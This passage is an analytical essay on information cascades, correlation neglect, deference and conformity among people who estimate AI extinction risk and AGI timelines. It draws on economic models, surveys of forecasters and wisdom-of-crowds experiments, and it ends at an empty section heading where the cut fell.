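Every private observation still counts for something in that model, but in an information cascade new ones stop counting at all. A person is in a cascade when, given what she has seen others do, her best choice is to do the same regardless of her own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee described the idea in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year.

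*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol choose in turn between two actions. Suppose they are deciding whether an AI model is dangerous. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

Ann tests the model, gets the result "dangerous", and reports it. Bob runs his own test, gets the same result, and reports it too. Carol's result is "safe", but she can work out that Ann and Bob must both have got "dangerous". The results are two to one against hers, so she also says "dangerous". She would have said that whatever her own test showed, so the fourth person learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was in. The same is true of everyone after that, so a thousand people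 could end up agreeing on the strength of two tests.

If two people's results conflict, they cancel out and the next person has only their own result to go on. With tests this reliable, an average of 3.6 people use their own results before a cascade begins, and one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer. If 99 people had published their results, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the average number of people who use their own results before a cascade stays below four even when the private evidence is barely better than chance.

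Cascades are also fragile. People who understand the situation know that the agreement rests on two tests, so publishing one contrary result of the same quality would be enough to make them use their own test results again. This may be why medical fashions, for example, can change suddenly.

Carol's evidence is lost to others because she can only say "dangerous" or "safe". If she gave an exact probability, and everyone knew how she had arrived at it, the next person could work out her test result. Cascades are therefore more likely in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to work on AI safety or sign an open letter, than in numerical estimates. But people rarely know how someone else arrived at a numerical estimate, so they usually can't recover the evidence behind it either.

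### Mistaking repetition for evidence

Carol isn't overconfident, because she knows how little evidence she has. People become overconfident when they forget that others have been listening to each other, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose the tenth person hears nine verdicts of "dangerous" and assumes each reflects a separate test. Each such test would double the odds, so he thinks the verdicts favor danger by 512 to 1, when the two real tests behind them favor it by only 4 to 1.

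People make this mistake in experiments, though not always. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reviews several earlier studies. In one, people neglected the correlation between sources even in a simple setting where the sources overlapped mechanically. In another, where everyone could see everyone before them, many participants correctly allowed for the copying. When it was harder to tell who had seen whom, their choices fit the naive assumption better than the correct one.

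The correct calculation can be counterintuitive. Suppose everyone starts at even odds. Ann finds evidence that doubles the odds, and says 2 to 1. Bob and Carol each hear Ann but not each other. Each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds again, so both say 4 to 1. Dan hears all three. If he multiplies their odds, he gets 32 to 1, which counts Ann's evidence three times. To count it once, he has to multiply Bob's odds by Carol's and then divide by Ann's, which gives 8 to 1. Bob's and Carol's odds already include Ann's evidence, so the higher her odds, the less of theirs can come from evidence they found themselves. Economists call this anti-imitation, and participants in the experiments hardly ever did it. Dan can do it only if he knows that Bob and Carol both heard Ann.

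People's estimates can become more correlated just because they see one another's. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which this happened and notes that it can make a crowd less accurate. Seeing others' estimates also narrows the spread of opinion, which people then take as a sign that the question is nearly settled.

Copying can make a group's estimates of AI risk too high or too low, because it spreads a mistaken 1% just as well as a mistaken 50%. People who think the risk is overblown sometimes cite copying inside the safety community as a reason to lower its estimates, but copying alone doesn't show that those estimates are too high. If everyone in a field took their view from one person, their agreement should count as one opinion, to be judged by that person's reasons.

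### Reporting two credences

To avoid this, Lewis suggests that people keep two credences and say which one they are giving. He thinks the independent impression is usually more helpful to publish, because others can combine it with their own, and that the all-things-considered credence is mostly for private use. Beatrice would tell people her independent impression of 40%, but bet using her all-things-considered credence of 60%.

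If everyone in the model of 100 people publishes a private observation, the average uses all 100 observations and has an error of 0.10. Each person can then privately adopt that average, so nobody has to hold a less accurate belief to keep the group's estimate accurate.

It is harder in practice, partly because people disagree about what an independent impression is. Suppose a researcher's model of AI development gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 30% chance the model is wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate is therefore 66%, before she has considered anyone else's opinion. Some people in her position would report 90% as their independent impression, and others would report 66%.

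People also lose track of where their beliefs came from. Maria, the engineer who went from 30% to 12% after hearing from four colleagues, can easily give both numbers that week. A year later, she has talked to those colleagues every day and read what they recommended. If someone asks for her independent impression, she may say 12% because it now feels like her own view. Even if she remembers 30%, her impression has probably changed since then through reading, much of which her colleagues chose.

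Keeping the two apart can also be discouraging. Lewis admits that many people may not be able to spend a career on an idea they think is probably a dead end, and that the best researchers may have to be overconfident. He thinks the community should correct for this overconfidence without celebrating it.

If the safety researcher whose own estimate is 90% gives a journalist only that number, readers will mistakenly assume that she would bet on it. If she gives only her all-things-considered estimate of 19%, which already includes her peers' opinions, other researchers may count those opinions again. She could avoid both problems by giving both numbers.

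Even a partial separation helps a great deal, so these difficulties don't defeat the proposal. Suppose people who used to defer at 0.9 try to report their independent impressions and only partly succeed, so that half of each report still comes from the crowd. The average of 100 such reports is worth 42 independent observers instead of 2.3. The practice can't remove correlation that comes from shared reading.

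### Naming the source

In 2022 Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, asked people to say who they were deferring to, which is easier than giving two numbers. His post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, is mainly about forecasts of when AI will reach human level, though he says that discussions of p(doom) could benefit too. He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave such forecasts had formed their own view, and that the rest were updating on one another's views as if they were independent, when those views might all have come from the same ten people or so.

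He worried that hearing the same forecasts repeated would make people too sure of their own, and that they might believe the community had worked the question out. He also worried that friends who talked mostly to each other might agree for no good reason, and that people who never discussed how they deferred would never have to check whether they were doing it sensibly.

Clarke asked people who deferred to say whom they were deferring to, and asked everyone else to find out how others had arrived at their views. For example, someone could say that she was following Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had studied the question at length, or admit that she had no view and didn't know whom to follow. He also invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to.

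Another of his examples is someone who spends half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model, which forecasts AI by comparing the computing power it needs with that of brains. Her forecast keeps any flaws in the model, so it is less independent of Cotra's than it looks. A commenter on the post thought a great deal was wrong with the model. He argued that the same method, applied to AI that could see as well as a primate, would predict a need for orders of magnitude more computation than such systems had actually used. Another commenter defended the model as by many measures the best publicly available, but agreed that its computing requirements were far too high. If they were right, a hundred people could each put their own numbers into the model and all make the same mistake.

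If people named their sources, Dan would know that Bob and Carol had both listened to Ann, and he could do his calculation properly. Naming sources also helps people see which estimates to reconsider when a source changes their mind, as does Shlegeris's practice of marking the steps taken on trust.

### Graceful deference and Wei Dai's objection

A researcher who writes as TsviBT made a similar request in November 2025 in *The problem of graceful deference*. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, he would explain how it might help with controlling advanced AI. He now wishes he had first said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" and then given the explanation.

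TsviBT considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but believes that widespread deference to him led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build dangerous AI. TsviBT recommends that people keep deferring where necessary but say when they are doing so. If a dozen people each say "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", a listener can examine one man's argument and check whether he really holds that view, instead of having to argue with what seems to be a consensus.

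TsviBT makes the same complaint about forecasts that human-level AI is less than a decade away. He thinks the consensus is somewhat overconfident and somewhat unreal, and he wishes that people who took it from others would admit it.

People may find it embarrassing to rely on someone else's opinion. TsviBT has noticed something similar in arguments about reprogenetics, the use of technology to influence the genes of future children. Some opponents raise one concern after another and stay just as uncomfortable when each is answered. He suspects that many of them are following other people's judgment, which he thinks is often sensible, but make up reasons because they feel they should have their own. That would make double counting even harder to detect, because a copied opinion would come with an argument that seems original.

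Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was the wrong example. Dai thought, and had said at the time, that Yudkowsky was making obvious strategic mistakes. According to Dai, Yudkowsky had believed a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while also making it safe, and hadn't worried enough that his plan would inspire competitors. He had also written so confidently that people deferred to him too much. Dai argued that deference may be unavoidable on most subjects, but that people planning to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first.

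TsviBT replied that any one of these questions could take a career, and that a young newcomer certainly couldn't master them all before starting work. He also said he wasn't defending deference. He had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer, and had used Yudkowsky as an example because deferring even to the best available person had gone badly. Dai accepted that he had partly misread the post, but pointed out that, according to the post, people could have avoided the failure just by saying they were deferring, without deferring less.

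Dai seems right about that sentence. Labels can correct the count without correcting the opinion. If everyone in 2016 had said that they worked on technical research because Yudkowsky did, outsiders would have known that the field's agreement was worth about one opinion, but the field would still have been doing the same research. Labels could have helped indirectly, by encouraging critics like Dai to aim at a single argument and encouraging others to listen to them. But people who didn't defer on the strategy would still have had to examine it.

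TsviBT is right that people can't all examine everything. Another reader thought Dai's real complaint was about deferring to the wrong person. Dai had suggested something similar himself when he said that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a problem but less good at choosing a strategy. This is close to Garfinkel's distinction between having original ideas and having accurate credences.

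### Who should defer

How much harm deference does depends on how a person's estimate is used. An official who has to decide whether to delay an AI model needs the most accurate estimate she can get. She should take everyone's opinion into account, and doing so causes little harm as long as nobody copies her estimate. If hundreds of people copy a researcher's estimates, she does more good by keeping those estimates independent, even if that makes them less accurate.

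In the model, a few such researchers greatly improve the average. Suppose the first ten of the 100 people report only their private observations, and the other 90 defer at 0.9 as before. The average is then worth about 16 independent observers instead of 2.3. The hundredth person's error falls from 0.60 to 0.25, although she defers as much as before. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a similar result from Banerjee's work, in which a group learns more if some of the early people can't see what others have done. They add that overconfidence can help for the same reason, because overconfident people rely more on their own evidence and so reveal it to others.

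If the ten independent people come last instead of first, the plain average of all 100 is equivalent to only 2.8 independent observers. Any early mistakes about AI risk have had years to spread, so a few more independent thinkers won't much improve a survey that weights everyone equally. But a reader who knows who the ten are can average their estimates alone and get the equivalent of ten independent observers. She can identify them only if people say how they arrived at their estimates.

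Most people in the field both do research and make decisions. A safety researcher choosing a job may sensibly rely on her colleagues' estimates while keeping them out of her papers. She can also work on a plan she doubts because her employer has chosen it, and organizations need some of that to get anything done. But after a few years she may come to believe the assumptions she works under, and an outsider may then mistake her for one more expert who reached them independently.

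## Evidence of copying among people who estimate AI risk

Two safety researchers who both put the risk at 25% may agree for different reasons. One may have taken the figure from the other. They may have read the same papers and separately come to the same conclusion. Or they may both have believed 25% before they knew anyone in the field, and joined it for that reason.

Only copying counts as herding, where people move their estimates toward their group's because they have seen what others in the group estimated. Each explanation calls for a different correction. If people copied, their agreement should count as fewer opinions. If they relied on the same evidence, their agreement should count for as much as that evidence is worth, and a reader can check the evidence. If they joined because they already agreed, each estimate may be a good independent impression, but the group's average leaves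 out everyone who thought the risk was small and went to do something else. Asking the group's members for their independent impressions wouldn't correct for the people who are missing.

### Whom people defer to on AI timelines

The most direct evidence is a survey that Clarke ran alongside his 2022 request that people name their sources. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people often discuss AI risk. The survey was open to anyone and covered timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, not the probability of extinction. Respondents named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

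The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, along with Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall pattern stayed the same.

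Clarke and McCaffary also tried grouping the views of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's model, because they depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

The results partly support Clarke's suspicion, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that most timelines come from about ten people. But so many respondents named themselves as the source that this can't explain all the answers, unless some respondents were mistaken about where their views came from. At least one probably was mistaken. This respondent couldn't remember writing "inside view" on the form but thought it likely, and admitted to having been too eager to claim one. The respondent actually had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from spending time with a group as from evidence. Forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had "trickled down"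 to the respondent, who would have given those forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time.

The survey can't show how common this is. People with independent views may have been more willing to answer, since others admire independent thinking. Clarke and McCaffary also acknowledge that the respondents were probably unrepresentative, that none of them said how much weight they gave each source, and that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague. A commenter suspected that some of the less famous people respondents named were themselves deferring to the famous ones, which would mean there was more deference than the answers show.

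A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI would soon reach a certain milestone. These people believed it because a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had also heard it from smart people, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore amounted to about one independent opinion. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

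Another commenter thought that people often defer while believing that they are weighing evidence. For example, someone hears a technical argument that AI is a certain number of years away and thinks the argument persuaded her, when it was really her trust in the speaker. She also mostly hears the arguments that her friends thought worth repeating. This makes copying hard to separate from shared evidence, because when a trusted person endorses an argument, the listener receives both evidence and an opinion to copy.

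The survey is now four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it or run a similar one on extinction risk. Newer evidence on timelines is indirect. In a January 2026 podcast episode, Rob Wiblin discussed why forecasts became much shorter after the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and then, in the second half of 2025, longer than they had been before those models came out. He considered changes of mood, confusion and surprising research results as explanations. Two shifts across a whole field in about a year look like herding, but people who never spoke to each other might also have changed their minds together because they were all watching the same models.

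### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

There is better recent data on the estimates themselves. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published.

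| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

The wide range of risk estimates is evidence against strong herding. In the model of 100 people who give 90% of the weight to the crowd's average, their guesses have about an eighth of the spread of independent guesses. If the leaders had started as far apart as the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey and then herded that strongly around 25%, the middle half of their estimates would run only from about 21% to 29%.

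Selection could explain the leaders' answers almost by itself. If we fit a bell curve in log-odds to the AI researchers' quartiles of 1% and 25%, and drop everyone below 5% (the lowest estimate any leader gave), the remaining estimates have a median of 24%, a mean of 34% and a middle half from 11% to 52%. These are nearly the same as the leaders' own figures.

The match is partly luck. The curve's median is 5.5%, whereas the researchers' actual median on the general question was 10%, and the two surveys didn't use identical questions. The match also doesn't prove that the leaders held these views before they joined the field. But it does mean that copying isn't needed to explain why safety leaders give higher estimates than other AI researchers, or why their estimates are somewhat closer together.

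People could still be copying within separate camps. The most common estimates were between 20% and 29%, but nine of the 59 leaders answered 70% or more. A 2021 survey of 44 people at AI safety organizations found a similar divide. It asked about existential risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 80% among respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, and 28% among respondents from the other organizations. Colleagues at MIRI may copy one another, but they also read the same work and chose to join an institute known for pessimism, and any of the three could explain the gap.

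Some of the leaders' disagreement may also come from defining the outcomes differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. If everyone had pictured the same outcomes, the estimates might have been closer together, which would somewhat weaken the case that the leaders weren't herding.

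The leaders agree much more about timelines. Half of them gave dates within the same five years for a 50% chance of AGI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of AI researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Full automation is a harder milestone than the leaders' AGI, and the researchers answered more than two years earlier, but neither difference seems large enough to explain why the researchers' dates are so much more spread out.

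Copying is more plausible for timelines, because forum users had said they followed a few well-known people on that subject. But selection must also contribute, since someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to make a career of AI safety today. Everyone can also see how good the latest models are, which is strong evidence about timelines but much weaker evidence about whether humanity will survive.

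Forecasters can agree on a date while each is very unsure of it. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. If people that unsure had worked separately from different evidence, their best guesses would probably be more than a few years apart. They can agree closely if they are all relying on the same thin evidence, or on each other.

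### Who attended, and what they had read

Critics of the leaders' survey suspected both selection and copying. One described an echo chamber in which the organizers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, tell them to read memos by central members of that group, poll them, and present the result as what the field's leaders think. The critic guessed the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

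An organizer accepted that attendees at a meeting about existential risk would mostly share such views. Another critic objected that several groups that worry about existential risk think quite differently from the one the organizers mostly drew on, and listed five, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

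The organizer said that staff highlighted a few memos at first but soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and that some of the highlighted ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, though the organizer didn't have full data on this. The organizers should be able to check whether the memos influenced people by comparing survey answers given before and after the memos appeared.

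The disputed memos were about priorities. They argued for more work on the danger that a few people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into that work. If the memos influenced anyone, the effect should appear in those answers. The memos are less likely to explain the estimates of extinction or disempowerment, which varied enormously.

The field as a whole has many of the conditions for both copying and selection. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live with, work with and date one another in a few cities and depend on a small circle of donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. One researcher who was hiring for a new team said it is much easier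 to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way selects for people who already belong, and living with colleagues gives them many chances to copy one another. The article gives good reasons to look for groupthink, but it doesn't measure how much anyone's estimate has moved.

### Whether the tournament's experts anchored on 5%

People can also copy estimates they have read. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of 0.05%, and one range of 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3%. A commenter doubted that the similarity was a coincidence and suggested that the experts had anchored, meaning that they started from the listed numbers and adjusted too little.

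Anchoring can affect such estimates, as the "1 in X" experiment suggests. But the superforecasters had the same background material as the experts, and their median was 0.38%. The commenter explained this by saying that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, and may have noticed that most of the listed estimates came from people connected with effective altruism. That is possible, but it makes the suspicion hard to refute, because any median far from 5% can be put down to resistance instead of counting as evidence against anchoring. The experts also disagreed far too much for most of them to have stayed close to 5%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more.

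Anchoring could also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's earlier estimates of around 10% as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to sound crazier than that. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model, so their estimates shared any flaws in it.

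People sometimes adjust their estimates to what they expect others to think, even when they haven't seen anyone else's estimate. One researcher noticed after two conversations that he had given uncharacteristically low chances of advanced AI arriving within ten years, because he thought high ones would put his listeners off. He also answered 65% in a survey but felt uneasy about it, because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. MacAskill has described pressure in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear which way social pressure moves the average.

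Even the layout of a form may affect estimates. Around the time of the 2021 survey, other researchers surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organizations. The 2021 survey let respondents enter any probability, and the median for risk from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended was 30%. The other survey had respondents choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Its median was 10%, although its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher. Fewer of its respondents came from MIRI, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the median in the 2021 survey was still 26% among people who named another employer. The list of options may explain part of the rest. Giving the two forms to randomly chosen halves of the same group would test this.

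### Experiments in which people saw one another's estimates

Experimenters can isolate copying by controlling what people see, and can tell whether it helps by asking questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers so far.

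When the students could see others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average hardly became more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who looked only at where the estimates clustered was more likely to be misled.

Copying still helped them individually. For any set of guesses,

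average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 9, 11 and 13. Their average is 11. If each moves halfway to the average, they guess 10, 11 and 12. The average is still 11, so it is no more accurate, but the individuals' mean squared error has fallen from 3.7 to 1.7.

Seeing other people's estimates can improve the average too. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had groups of 40 people estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. After answering alone, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise twice. Measured in standard deviations of the first answers, the spread within groups fell from 0.96 to 0.55 over 13 trials, and the error of the group's average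 fell from 0.70 to 0.62. That error fell in 12 of the trials. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, so the average moved toward their answers.

In other groups, everyone could see the estimate of one central person but not each other's. Social influence made the average less accurate in those groups, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* A field where many people follow Cotra or Yudkowsky looks more like these groups than like one where everyone listens to four random colleagues.

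A central figure doesn't always do harm, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first guesses were far too high, giving some individuals extra influence tended to improve the group's average, because a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of those few and can pull the average back down. When first guesses were more evenly spread, groups did better with equal influence. Estimates of AI risk are also quite skewed, but using the median would limit the effect of a few very high answers without requiring the whole field to follow one person.

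The experiment most like real forecasting took place on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) found that users who looked at other forecasts before making their own were individually more accurate, but the average was less accurate when more of them had looked. This might have been because users chose to look more often when a company was hard to predict. So in 2015 Da and Huang got the website to hide the other forecasts from randomly chosen users, and paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the others.

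Individual blind forecasts were less accurate than those made by people who could see others' forecasts, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, a result at least that good would happen by luck about 2% of the time, much more often than the one in 10,000 that Da and Huang report. In a pilot with 13 companies, users made a blind forecast, saw the others' forecasts and could then revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts was clearly better than the average after revision for ten companies and worse for two.

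Estimize then began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own. Its average forecast had been more accurate than Wall Street's for 57% of the companies before the experiments, and it was more accurate for 64% in the year after the change. Other things may also have changed, so this is weaker than the experimental evidence. Da and Huang also found that users whose forecasts were viewed most pulled later forecasts toward their own, though these users were no more accurate than anyone else.

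The last two experiments probably differed largely because Becker's participants all wrote down an answer before they saw anyone else's, whereas Estimize users could look first. People nearly always hear others' estimates of AI risk before they make their own. The improvement in Becker's groups also depended on accurate people sticking to their answers. Someone who has carefully counted the pennies in a jar has a good reason to be confident, but nobody knows whether the people least willing to change their estimates of human extinction are also the most accurate. So if people who estimate AI risk do copy each other, the result is likely to be closer to what happened on Estimize.

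### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could show why people agree about extinction risk, even though nobody can check their estimates against the truth. It would have to begin before they enter the field. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, would be a good place to recruit participants, since the publication Transformer reports that applications to the program have grown about twentyfold in three years.

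Applicants and a comparison group of AI students who hadn't applied would first estimate the probability of one clearly defined event by a fixed date. The experimenters would then randomly divide the applicants into three groups. The first would read the main arguments on both sides, with all names and numbers removed. The second would see only numbers, with half the group shown the superforecasters' estimates and the other half shown the safety leaders'. The third would get nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probability again.

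| Explanation | Applicants' first estimates | After arguments without numbers | After numbers without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already higher than other students' | Little change | Little change |
| Shared evidence | Similar to other students' | Move in a common direction | Little change |
| Copying | Similar to other students' | Little change | Move toward whichever numbers they saw |

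Selection, argument and copying probably all contribute, so it would be useful to measure how much each one does. Suppose the median estimate is 5% among ordinary AI students, 12% among applicants, and 25% among people who have spent a year in the field. Selection has then multiplied the odds by 2.6, and something during the year has multiplied them by another 2.4. If the arguments alone multiply applicants' odds by 1.5, and the safety leaders' numbers alone multiply them by 1.6, the two effects together would account for the increase during the year. On these invented figures, selection would explain about half of the total gap in log-odds, and copying about a quarter.

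The experimenters should also give some readers arguments with a serious flaw. If those readers move as far as the people who read sound ones, the arguments aren't working as evidence. Movement toward other people's numbers wouldn't by itself be a mistake, since those numbers are some evidence for applicants. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposed a way to judge whether people move too far. The commenter would ask people about a claim on which they have no evidence, show them the probability that an expert or a layperson gives it, and ask again. Their new odds would then be compared with the product of their old odds and the other person's, which is the right answer in a simple model where the two people hold separate evidence.

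Looking at a list of numbers for a few minutes doesn't closely resemble spending years among colleagues. To study the longer-term effect, researchers could follow applicants who were narrowly accepted and applicants who narrowly missed a place. The two groups should have started with similar beliefs, so if their estimates were far apart a year later, initial selection couldn't be the reason. The comparison wouldn't show whether copying or evidence caused the difference, so the randomized groups are still necessary.

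The main obstacle is the number of people required. If applicants' estimates vary as much as those of the AI researchers in December 2024, and each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that multiplies the odds by 1.6.

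## What happens when forecasters try to match the consensus

The researcher who answered 65% in a survey felt uneasy because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. He could have felt better by answering 30%, but that would have been conformity, not deference. Someone who conforms changes the number she reports but not her belief, and may do so even if she is sure her colleagues are wrong. People often conform to avoid looking foolish. Forecasting researchers have also paid people to predict each other's answers, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster.

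### Morris and Shin's model

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) turned this idea into a model. It was written with investors and central banks in mind, but the mathematics also fits people who estimate AI risk and care what their colleagues will think.

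Everyone in the model wants to be close to the truth and close to everyone else. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person puts on matching others. Her best report is then

report = (1 − *r*) × (her estimate of the truth) + *r* × (the average report she expects from others)

On the log-odds scale, the researcher who believes 65% and expects others to say 10% would report 31% if *r* were 0.5.

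What she expects others to say depends on what they have seen. Public information, such as a published survey, reaches everyone. Private information, such as her own reading of the arguments, reaches only her. Let *a* be the precision of the public information and *b* the precision of the private information. If she cared only about the truth, she would give the public information a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If she and everyone else also want to match each other, the weight rises to

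*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

With *a* = *b* and *r* = 0.8, it goes from 50% to 83%.

This happens because public information is both evidence about the truth and a good guide to what others will report, since they have all seen it. Her private information is just as good a guide to the truth, but a much worse guide to their reports. She also knows that the others are leaning toward the public estimate for the same reason, so she leans toward it even more. Suppose a survey's estimate of the risk is 5%, her estimate from her own reading is 50%, and she thinks the two are equally reliable. Her honest estimate would be 19%, but with *r* = 0.8 she reports 8%.

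The table shows how this affects a very large group. The public and private information both have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the private errors are independent.

| Weight on matching others | Weight on public information | Typical error of one report | Typical error of the average | Spread of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
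| 0.8 | 83% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Averaging cancels only the private errors. When nobody conforms, the average is much more accurate than a single report. At a conformity level of 0.8, the average is hardly more accurate than a single report, although the reports are three times as close together and the group looks far more certain.

Morris and Shin add that someone who cares only about the accuracy of a group's average would want the group's members to rely mostly on their private information. With 100 people, each with private information as precise as the public information, the best weight on the public information is about 1%. Even people with no wish to conform give it more weight than is best for the average, which is another reason to publish independent impressions.

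A published survey of AI risk probably makes its readers more accurate, even if they conform, but it makes the average of their later estimates less informative than it looks. The paper's best-known result is that better public information can make people's actions less accurate, but the economist Lars Svensson replied that this happens only in very special circumstances, and that more public information is otherwise good. In the model, private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information before a small improvement in the public information makes actions less accurate. Few people can claim that their own reading of the arguments on AI is that much more precise than a published survey.

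### Reciprocal scoring

Conformity would be less of a problem if the answer forecasters expected from each other were the true one. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to bring this about by dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

A forecaster trying to match another team's answer doesn't know what that team will say, but she knows that its members are good forecasters trying to get the answer right. Her best guess at their answer should therefore be her best guess at the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking.

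Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on any of several answers. Suppose three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and get paid only if they agree. They could do no work and say zero, search the web and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing her answer. But if they know that one of them always does the work, the others have to do it too to get paid.

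Karger and colleagues also argue mathematically that forecasters will report honestly, but they assume that each forecaster has only private information. In Morris and Shin's formula this means *a* = 0, so the weight on public information is zero however strongly people want to match each other. If there is any public information, the weight on it approaches 100% as *r* approaches 1. People who estimate AI risk share a great deal of public information, including lists of one another's estimates, so the argument gives little reason to think they will report honestly.

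The same difficulty appears in one of the paper's own examples, in which a forecaster has read a useful article in a language that few people know. If she thinks the other team hasn't seen it, she will earn more by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This would work for an article, but a judgment formed over years of training AI systems is harder to share.

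A forecaster might also think the other team is biased, in which case she would earn more by copying the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong track records are well calibrated, so she has no reason to expect bias. But the two sides disagree about whether those records mean anything for AI risk. Someone who believes 20%, and knows that most superforecasters say less than 1%, would have to report less than 1% to get paid.

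### Tests on questions with answers

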